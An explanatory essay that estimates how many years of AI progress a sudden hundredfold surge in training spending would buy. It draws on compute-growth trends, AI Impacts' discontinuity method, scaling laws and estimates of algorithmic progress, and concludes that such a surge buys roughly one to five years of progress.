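# How many years of AI progress could a sudden surge in spending buy?

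## Budgets, training compute and years of trend

A large AI model acquires its abilities in a training run. For weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts text or carries out tasks well. The developer pays for the chips and electricity, and the cost of the largest runs has risen steeply every year. In a spending surge, a government or a company with new backers might spend a hundred times the usual amount on a single run, compressing several years of that growth into one step. The resulting model would presumably be better than its contemporaries. But the industry was already heading towards runs of that size, so a natural measure of the gain is how many years early the model arrives.

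Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost around $500 million to train, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases on the inputs to AI. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a rough press estimate of $500 million to $1 billion, assuming 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. A hundredfold surge from this level would mean spending $50 billion to $100 billion on one model.

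### From money to compute

Training compute links spending to models. It is the total number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform in a training run. Researchers measure it in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each addition or multiplication is one FLOP, so Epoch AI counts a combined multiply-and-add as two. Because the totals are so large, researchers compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and its GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2023, an increase of a little under two orders of magnitude. A hundredfold increase is exactly two orders of magnitude, and is roughly the step that OpenAI took from one whole-number GPT generation to the next until GPT-5 broke the pattern.

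When a developer publishes no figure, outsiders can estimate one from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × fraction of the peak achieved × seconds of training

A calculation in the discussion of *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the method. The calculation is for 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. Running them for three months at 40% of that speed gives about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

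The cost of a training run is the number of chips, times the hours they run, times the price of a chip-hour. The compute is proportional to the chip-hours, so if the price holds and the chips work as efficiently in a bigger cluster, a hundred times the money buys a hundred times the compute. But if the surge doubled the price of a chip-hour, because the buyer had to outbid others for scarce hardware, a hundredfold budget would buy only fifty times the compute. The budget multiplier is how many times more money the developer spends than before. The years gained depend instead on the compute multiplier, M, which is how many times more training compute goes into the run.

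Training compute here means the compute used for the final run. Before that run, a developer does many smaller ones to find out which methods work, and these use experimental compute. Epoch AI found that final runs accounted for a minority of spending on research and development compute at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A hundredfold increase for one run is therefore different from a hundredfold increase in a laboratory's whole research budget.

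### How fast the largest runs grow

Measuring how far a spending surge would put AI ahead of schedule requires a trend to compare it with. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, which is a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. In this kind of analysis, Epoch AI counts a language model as "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released. The yearly growth factor is the trend growth, g.

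Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Epoch estimates that training costs are rising 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49x a year. Together these give growth of 5.2x a year, close to the whole trend, although Epoch measured the second rate only from 2023. The extra money pays for more chips and for longer training runs, and the longer runs account for about a third of the scaling since 2018. A surge raises only spending, because buying more chips does not immediately make them better.

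A constant growth rate fits frontier training compute well from May 2020 to December 2023. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, an analysis of data up to May 2024, tested rates of 4x and 5x a year, starting from GPT-3 in May 2020. These rates give 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. For Google's Gemini Ultra, in December 2023, they give 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵, and the estimate is 5 × 10²⁵. The analysis also found that growth at the frontier had been faster before about 2018, and Epoch was not confident about why it slowed. Growth of 5x a year may therefore not continue.

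There is little public evidence on the training compute of 2026 models. In a September 2026 copy of Epoch's summary, the largest known run was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research vice-president told reporters the company had used more than 100,000 chips to pre-train GPT-6 Astra (pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage). The report calls Astra OpenAI's largest training project so far but gives no operation count. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) informally estimates, from available hardware, 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a leading model of 2026, "probably Mythos 5", a model by Anthropic. One year of growth at 5x from Grok 4 would give 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice that estimate. Estimates from hardware can easily be off by a factor of two, so this gap doesn't show whether the trend has held through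 2026.

The trend also describes the largest training runs, which do not always produce the best models. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but still beat it on many tasks. Epoch found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the compute used in the largest run to date kept growing by about 5x a year.

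### Years of progress as a unit

The practice of measuring a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate comes from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. To judge whether AI was likely to leap forward abruptly on the way to human-level performance, its researchers looked at how often other technologies had done so. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have suggested, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came.

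AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, and looked for metrics with a usable historical record, such as the height of the tallest structure or the speed of a message across the Atlantic. For each new data point, they judged what the earlier trend had been, usually a straight line or an exponential, and calculated its average rate between the first and last points of the period they had chosen. They then worked out how many years that trend would have taken to get from the previous data point to the new one, and subtracted the years that had actually passed between them.

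In their example, a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year. It stood at 600 five years ago, and a new development now takes it to 800. That increase of 200 units equals 100 years of growth at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the elapsed years are subtracted, a century without any progress followed by a century's worth all at once counts as no discontinuity, since the jump only returns the technology to its old trend.

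AI Impacts called a jump of at least ten years of progress a "substantial" discontinuity and one of at least a hundred years a "large" one. It called a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier data regular enough for the new point to be a clear departure. Across 38 trends, the group found that 63 separate events produced 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust. One was the arrival of nuclear weapons, which represented about seven thousand years of progress in energy per weight of explosive. The collection includes two AI histories, and the jumps in both were smaller. AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of a very short trend, and computer chess ratings show no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018.

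These counts don't measure how often technologies jump in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound. The size of a discontinuity also depends heavily on the curve one extrapolates. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size grew exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if it followed a hyperbola, which curves upward faster.

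Applying the method to a spending surge takes one change. The quantity in AI Impacts' example grows by addition, whereas training compute grows by multiplication, so the division has to happen on logarithms. Let the largest run before the surge use C operations. On trend, the largest run t years later uses C × gᵗ. The surge delivers a run of M × C. The trend would have reached that size when gᵗ = M, and solving for t gives

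gross years = ln M / ln g

If the surge run finishes T years after the starting point, the world has moved T years along the trend in the meantime, and so

net years = ln M / ln g − T

If compute grows 5x a year, a hundredfold increase is worth 2.9 gross years of growth (ln 100 / ln 5 = 4.61 / 1.61). This is the same as two orders of magnitude at 0.7 a year. If the developer needs one year to assemble the chips and train the model, 1.9 net years remain, and if it needs two years, 0.9 remain. If it needs 2.9 years, no net gain remains, because the model would only match the trend at the time it was finished.

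The number of gross years gained depends on the logarithm of M, so each further factor of ten adds the same 1.4 years, even though it costs more than the one before. A tenfold surge buys 1.4 gross years and a thousandfold surge buys 4.3. The measured uncertainty in g changes the answer only modestly. A hundredfold surge is worth 3.3 gross years if g is 4x a year and 2.6 if it is 6x, the two ends of Epoch's interval. Replacing the compute trend with a different one, such as the trend in spending, can change the answer more.

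By AI Impacts' standards, a hundredfold surge in AI is not a discontinuity. With growth of 5x a year and no delay, M would have to be 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, to count as even a ten-year discontinuity. The bar is so high because the trend is so fast. In a technology whose main metric improved by 2% a year, a hundredfold jump would equal more than 230 years of progress. A jump of only a few years could still have large consequences if it carried AI across a threshold, a level of compute or capability at which a small further gain has a disproportionately large effect.

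The formula also converts errors in compute estimates into errors in years. Epoch AI's *AI models* database labels its estimates "Confident" if they should be right within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. At 5x a year, those factors equal 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1 years. A speculative estimate could therefore be off by most of the years that a hundredfold surge would buy. These errors affect comparisons between released models, but not hypothetical surges, for which M is stipulated.

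### From compute to capability

The years counted so far are years of growth in compute. A model that is 2.9 years ahead of trend in compute may not be 2.9 years ahead in capability, because compute is only one of the inputs that improve in a normal year.

Algorithmic progress means better methods and data that reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A recent example is the training techniques behind "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold for the same performance.

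Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from algorithmic progress since a reference date. If today's methods need a quarter of the compute that methods needed at that date, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Other measures are based on what models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI) into a single score. The score has no natural unit and is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, a record in November 2026.

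The time horizon, devised by the evaluation organisation METR, does have a natural unit, which is the time a skilled person would take to do a task. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

Gains on either measure convert into trend-equivalent years in the same way. The frontier ECI score has lately risen by a roughly constant number of points a year, so dividing a gain by that number gives the years, as in AI Impacts' example of 600 and 800 units. The time horizon has grown exponentially, like compute, so its conversion requires logarithms.

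## The view that a hundredfold surge buys about three years

The simplest estimate of what a surge would gain divides the size of the jump by the speed of the trend. Written out as an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's capability rises roughly with the logarithm of its training compute, so each further factor of ten adds about the same amount.
2. The training compute of the largest runs already multiplies several-fold every year.
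3. The largest surge that anyone could plausibly fund is a few orders of magnitude.
4. A surge therefore puts AI ahead by a few years of the existing trend. At 5x a year, a hundredfold increase is worth 2.9 gross years.

If this is right, a single project can't jump decades ahead of everyone else by spending alone.

### The case for gradual progress

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, both published cases for gradual progress in February 2018. *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018) introduced a collection of every argument Grace knew for expecting a sudden leap near the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what people can do. She found none of them "that compelling yet", but thought she was probably missing something, because many people who had considered the question disagreed with her.

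AI Impacts' collection, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), starts from the fact that other technologies have rarely jumped ahead by ten years' worth of progress. Its example from AI is computer chess, where ratings jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress at the earlier rate.

One argument in the collection resembles the case of a spending surge. Humans achieve far more than other apes, and one obvious difference is brain size, so perhaps adding hardware to an AI would also bring disproportionate gains. AI Impacts answered that if hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it, and that it would be "surprising if we left that value on the table until the end".

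The same collection illustrates the economics with a hypothetical gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers stuck at 100 metres per second would pay almost a hundred times as much to reach the higher speed. When one succeeded, the buyer would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would hardly jump.

This reasoning supports the third premise. By the time more compute is clearly worth having, developers have already bought much of it, which leaves less room for a surge. But this holds only if developers can raise the money. A government could still outspend companies that saw the same opportunity but couldn't finance it. AI Impacts also left sudden jumps in hardware for a later section, and a spending surge is that kind of jump.

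Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as inheriting the "gradualist torch" from the economist Robin Hanson. Christiano's essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, argues that before anyone has "an incredibly intelligent AI", someone will probably have "a slightly worse AI", which will already be changing the world. He expected AI's usefulness to improve steadily because developers are trying to increase it. Evolution, by contrast, was not selecting for the ability to do science, so the gap between chimpanzees and humans is weaker evidence about AI than it seems.

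Neither Grace nor Christiano calculated how many years of progress a given amount of compute would buy. That calculation requires a measured relationship between compute and performance, and the best-known one appeared two years later.

### Loss and the logarithm of compute

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the loss is near zero if the model was confident in that token and large if it was confident in a different one. Pre-training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over a large body of text.

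Kaplan and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that the loss falls as a power law in training compute:

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute, C₀ is a constant they fitted to their results, and the exponent is approximate. The relationship assumes the developer splits the compute sensibly between a larger model and more training.

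Multiplying compute, C, by 100 multiplies the loss by 100^(−0.05), or 0.79, which cuts it by about a fifth. A model with a loss of 3.0 would improve to 2.4. At a loss of 3.0, the model's uncertainty is on average equivalent to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, since e³ is about 20. At 2.4, it is equivalent to choosing among 11. Another hundredfold increase would cut the remaining loss by about a fifth, a smaller absolute reduction than the first.

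Because the exponent is so small, the power law nearly matches a logarithm over a few orders of magnitude. For a hundredfold increase in compute, the power law gives a cut of 21%, and a straight line in the logarithm of compute (0.05 × ln 100) gives 23%. The first premise is based on this approximation.

The exponent doesn't affect the number of years, however. The trend of 5x more compute each year cuts the loss by 7.7% a year, and over 2.9 years those cuts compound to the same 21% that the surge delivers at once. An exponent of 0.1 would make both cuts bigger but leave the answer at 2.9 years, because the surge and the trend end at the same amount of compute. The conversion works for any measure of capability that depends on compute alone and keeps rising with it. If the measure rises with the logarithm of compute, each of those years also brings roughly the same improvement, whereas on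 a curve with a steep section, a few years could contain most of the gain that matters.

Later research changed the details of the loss law. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model and relatively little into more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022), from DeepMind, found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on 1.4 trillion tokens. On a wide range of tasks, it beat Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that had used about the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens.

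Hoffmann and colleagues also gave the loss a floor, because some of what comes next in a text is impossible to predict. With N parameters and D tokens, their fitted formula is

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

For Chinchilla this gives a loss of 1.94, of which 0.25 is above the floor of 1.69. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a hundred times the compute allows ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. The loss then falls to 1.81, which reduces the total by only 6% but halves the part above the floor. A hundredfold surge therefore cuts the loss by a fifth, by 6% or by half, depending on the formula and on whether one counts the floor.

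None of these percentages measures usefulness. Loss is an average over all tokens, many of which are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common phrase. A model that improved only on the few tokens on which a proof or program depends could become far more useful while its average loss barely changed. The laws also describe models as they come out of pre-training. Further training can make two products built on the same pre-trained model very different, and much of the recent improvement in reasoning models came from such training and from letting models work longer on each answer.

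Some forecasting models connect compute directly to capability, without using loss. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* presents a framework in which effective compute determines how capable an AI is, and its capability determines how many tasks it can automate. This is a stronger assumption than a loss law, since nobody has measured a comparably regular relationship between compute and the share of human work that AI can do.

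### Surges of different sizes

If capability depends on compute, multiplying compute by M gives ln M / ln g gross years of progress, where g is the factor by which compute normally grows each year. The table shows the results for growth of 4x and 5x a year. The cost column starts from Grok 4's cost of $500 million and assumes that prices stay constant, so the budget also grows by a factor of M.

| Compute multiplier (M) | Cost of the run | Gross years at 4x a year | Gross years at 5x a year |
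|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5 billion | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | $50 billion | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | $500 billion | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | $5 trillion | 6.6 | 5.7 |

The last $4.5 trillion in the table buys no more time than the first $4.5 billion, which takes a developer from an ordinary run to one ten times larger. There may not be enough chips or electricity for the runs in the lower rows.

At growth of 5x a year, a ten-year jump would require a nearly ten-millionfold surge. From the same starting point, that would cost almost $5 quadrillion, roughly forty times the world's annual economic output. At 4x a year, the surge would be about a millionfold, which would still cost $500 trillion.

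### Which trend to measure against

The main objection to the three-year figure is that it depends on which trend is used, as with the steamship *Great Eastern*. Several trends are plausible for AI compute, and they lead to very different answers for the same hundredfold surge.

| Quantity that grows | Growth per year | Gross years bought by a hundredfold surge |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest runs | 5x | 2.9 |
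| OpenAI's total computing power | 4x | 3.3 |
| Computing power of the largest AI data centre | 3.3x | 3.9 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | 5.0 |
| Computing power per dollar of AI supercomputers | 1.3x | 17.6 |

The argument for the first row is that it measures what the surge changes, which is the size of the largest training runs. The past growth rate of those runs is the most direct evidence available of when somebody would have trained a model that large without the surge.

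But the largest training runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips, which can't go on indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI tripled its data centre power capacity in both 2024 and 2025. Because its hardware also became more efficient, its computing power grew about 4x a year. Worldwide, newly installed AI compute grew by only 2.7x in 2025, so OpenAI was taking a larger share of the total.

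According to Epoch AI's research list, *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute kept growing 4x a year while the world's grew 2.5x, they would use all of it about three years later. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's.

A developer can also make its largest training run grow faster than its total compute by giving that run a larger share. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that this could keep training compute growing at 5x a year for another one to two years, even if the time needed to build new capacity slows the growth of total compute. After that, training compute would have to grow more slowly too.

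These limits are the argument for using chip sales. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, when developers rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips could explain the apparent slowdown. At 2.5x a year, a hundredfold surge is worth five years. The record for computing capacity at a single site has grown faster than this, but slower than the largest training runs. Epoch AI reports that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year.

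A forecast can combine the fast and slow rates. If training compute grows 5x a year for two more years and 2.5x a year after that, the first two years give a factor of 25 and the remaining factor of 4 takes another year and a half, so a hundredfold surge is worth about 3.5 years. If the slowdown comes after one year, the surge is worth about 4.3 years. An expected slowdown makes a surge more valuable because the rest of the industry takes longer to reach the same amount of compute.

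The 1.3x yardstick is the yearly growth in computing performance per dollar. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or about 2.5x a year, while their hardware cost rose 1.9x a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 1.3x. Someone who favours this yardstick would argue that a surge is extra money, so it should be compared with a developer whose budget stays the same. At 1.3x a year, that developer would have to wait 17 to 18 years for hardware to become a hundred times cheaper.

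Small differences in how fast computing gets cheaper change the result a lot. If chip performance per dollar grows 1.49x a year, as Epoch estimates, a hundredfold gain takes 11.5 years. At the compute-centric slides' figure of about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year over the last decade, it takes 20 years.

Gradualists reply that budgets would have grown anyway. Higher spending already drives most of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Annualised, the latter is close to $40 billion, or about ninety times the 2023 figure. These figures cover all of Anthropic's computing, not just one training run. Still, a developer's compute budget rose almost a hundredfold in about three years without anyone regarding it as a break in the trend.

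The claim that a hundredfold surge buys 17 years assumes that spending would otherwise have stopped growing. That could happen if investors lost interest or a law capped budgets, and a government that then spent a hundred times more would be more than a decade ahead. By the same measure, even a fourteenfold surge would buy ten years. But the assumption is wrong for AI today, because spending is still growing.

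Epoch AI's *AI progress is about to speed up* observes that AI spending seems to grow "in fits and bursts", rising sharply at certain moments and then staying flat for a few years. Someone who measured the trend only during a flat period would get a low growth rate and conclude that a surge buys many years, even though the next burst might be about to start. Measuring over a longer period reduces this error, but the resulting trend already includes earlier surges, each of which looked large at the time.

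How far ahead of schedule a surge would put AI depends on what developers would otherwise have done, so the surge should be measured against the expected growth of the largest training runs, including any slowdown that is already foreseeable. By this measure, a hundredfold surge buys about three to five gross years. The lower figure assumes that training compute keeps growing 5x a year, and the upper figure assumes that its growth immediately slows to that of chip sales.

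### What three years amounts to

AI now changes a great deal in three years, though that is short compared with the decades in AI Impacts' collection of other technologies. Epoch AI finds that the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. At that rate, it would rise about 40 points in 2.9 years.

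Epoch fixes its scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Forty points is twice the gap between their scores.

Two other OpenAI models are almost exactly 40 points apart. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 122, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 162. Between them, GPT-4o reached 129 in May 2024, and o1, an early reasoning model, reached 143 that December. GPT-5 then added seven points, and GPT-5.5 Pro another 12. A surge worth three years of progress at the recent rate would produce a gain of this size in one step.

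The two models were also released 2.9 years apart, but this is partly a coincidence. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126, four points more than the June version. The frontier gained less than four points between March 2023 and June 2024, and has advanced much faster since. Epoch's confidence intervals are also wide enough to change the score gap between the two models by several points.

A surge that buys a given number of years of progress at the trend rate could therefore produce very different improvements in different periods. Models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year, according to Epoch, and at that pace 2.9 years would be worth 17 points.

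In some forecasts, three years is enough to transform the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Those are calendar years in which AI also speeds up its own development, so they contain more progress than three years of today's trend. Still, Davidson's forecast has no sudden jumps, so Grace and Christiano could accept it and keep their view that progress is gradual.

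Adding 40 points to Claude Fable 5.2's record score of 174 gives 214, which the current trend of 14 points a year would reach in late 2029. A hundredfold surge would produce a model with that score early only if compute alone accounted for the trend, but part of the rise comes from algorithmic progress.

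## The view that algorithmic progress makes the gain smaller

AI capability grows through both more compute and better methods, but a spending surge adds only compute. Dividing the surge by the growth of compute alone understates the trend's speed, so the simple argument's estimate of 2.9 gross years is too high.

### Adding algorithms to the trend

Effective compute combines the two sources. Let a be the yearly factor of algorithmic progress, so that with a = 3, a developer needs a third as much compute each year to reach the same capability. If the largest run today uses C operations, the trend brings effective compute to C × gᵗ × aᵗ after t years. A surge run that starts today uses M × C operations but only today's methods. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives

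gross years = ln M / (ln g + ln a)

If compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic progress multiplies that by 3, effective compute grows 15x a year, and a hundredfold surge is worth 1.7 gross years. If algorithmic progress is 6x a year, effective compute grows 30x a year and the surge is worth 1.4 gross years. If algorithmic progress is 60x a year, one of the highest estimates, the surge is worth 0.8 gross years.

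The table applies the formula to the compute trends from the previous section. The last row shows the result if training compute stops growing.

| Yearly growth of compute | No algorithmic progress | 3x a year | 6x a year | 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x (largest training runs) | 2.9 years | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 2.5x (chip sales) | 5.0 years | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3x (computing power per dollar) | 17.6 years | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
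| No growth | never | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

The choice of compute trend matters much less once algorithmic progress is included. If budgets stay flat, algorithmic progress of 3x a year cuts the surge's gain from more than 17 years to 3.4. Even a developer whose compute never grew again would gain the equivalent of a hundredfold increase in compute in about four years, provided algorithmic progress continued at the same rate without more compute.

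The correction also changes how much a delay shortens the lead. Suppose the developer needs a year to assemble the chips and then trains with the best methods available at that point. Everyone else's compute has grown 5x in the meantime, so the surge run uses 20 times as much compute as other runs of that date, with the same methods. If algorithmic progress is 3x a year, that puts it 1.1 years ahead (ln 20 / ln 15). If the developer had to fix its methods at the outset, the lead would be 0.7 years, which is the gross gain of 1.7 years minus the year of delay.

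### A common scale for models

The formula needs a value for algorithmic progress, and measuring it requires comparing the capabilities of models from different years. A single benchmark is bad for this because early models all score near zero if it is hard, and recent models all score near 100% if it is easy.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one scale. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, assigned each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, and chose the values that best reproduced the published scores using the relationship

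score = σ(steepness × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the steepness sets how quickly scores rise around that point. The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared, because the scores of other models tested on both benchmarks determine how much the benchmarks differ in difficulty.

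The zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with rescaled numbers.

Ho and colleagues did not use release dates or training compute in the fit, yet the frontier rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

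They then estimated how much of a model's capability comes from compute, using the relationship

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope, k, is the capability gained for each unit increase in the logarithm of compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so fitting k across all models at once would attribute some of the gains from methods to compute. The researchers therefore fitted k within families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size.

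Only three families had enough data, all of them from Meta, with four models in each. The slopes were 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, and the average was 0.168.

With k fixed, subtracting the contribution of compute from each model's capability leaves b. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 units a year. A developer would have to multiply its compute by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, to get the same improvement from compute alone, so the study's central estimate of algorithmic progress is 6x a year. The estimates from the separate families range from 1x to 50x, including statistical error.

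### A hundredfold surge on the capability scale

The slope and the frontier rate convert a surge into years without any estimate of algorithmic progress. A hundredfold increase in compute raises capability by 0.168 × ln 100, or 0.77 units. The frontier rises 0.55 units a year, so the surge is worth 1.4 gross years of progress.

This matches the formula's result for 6x algorithmic progress but doesn't independently confirm it, since both depend on the same slope. The direct method does avoid having to split the trend between compute and algorithms, which is hard when so little is known about the compute of recent models.

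A gain of 0.77 units is about three-quarters of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It equals roughly 18 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which define the index's scale, are 0.84 units apart in the study and 20 points apart on the index. A hundredfold surge starting from Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 would therefore reach about 192, well short of the 214 expected after three years on trend. The index has recently risen 14 points a year, so 18 points is about 1.3 years of progress.

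The researchers also found that capability on their scale predicts METR's time horizon fairly well. In their fit, a gain of 0.77 units corresponds to a time horizon about 17 times longer. A model that could complete half of two-hour tasks would then be able to complete half of 35-hour tasks.

Most of the uncertainty in the 1.4-year estimate comes from the slope, which is estimated from twelve models. Using the slope of the flattest model family gives 1.0 years, and using the steepest gives 1.7. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the low slope for LLaMA 3.1 but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they fitted all the models together despite the bias, the slope was 0.22, which would give 1.8 years.

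The number of years a surge buys also depends on how fast the frontier is already advancing. The best-fitting break in the trend was in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The same surge would have been worth 2.2 years of progress at the earlier rate and is worth 1.1 years at the later one.

### Estimates from 3x to 60x

Until recently, the usual figure for algorithmic progress was 3x a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study led by Anson Ho. The study covered models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training. Later estimates are mostly higher, and in Epoch AI's review of them, their error bars together run from about 1.1x to 300x a year.

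The review describes two ways of producing such an estimate. One is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. There are often only a handful of models to draw the line through, which can lead to absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a monthly rate of algorithmic progress implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, each year.

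The other way is to fit a statistical model that relates compute, capability and time. This uses more of the data but depends on assumptions that may be wrong. One common assumption is that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. But some laboratories have better methods and data than others, and if they also use more compute, the model can't separate the effects of the two advantages. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the results substantially in either direction, and that progress might be as much as nine times slower than one such study had estimated.

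The two methods also share some weaknesses. Developers publish little about the compute they use after pre-training, so the estimates miss much of the progress in reasoning models. They may also tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is in ordinary use.

The review nevertheless concludes that several-fold progress a year is likely, because different approaches all point to it. Its best guess is 10x a year once all training compute is included, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. The agreement between approaches may be weaker evidence than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates of 3x to 4x a year agree only by coincidence, since two are for training efficiency and the third is for the efficiency of running a finished model.

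The 60× figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The analysis applied the first of the two methods to models from 2023 to 2025. It measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level on the index, it fitted a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model.

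The rates for individual levels ranged from 2x to about 30,000x a year, with a median of 16x. An average weighted toward the levels with better data was 57x. MIRI checked this result against two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the compute and performed better, which is broadly consistent with a rate of 60x a year. After considering other evidence, MIRI settled on an overall estimate of 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

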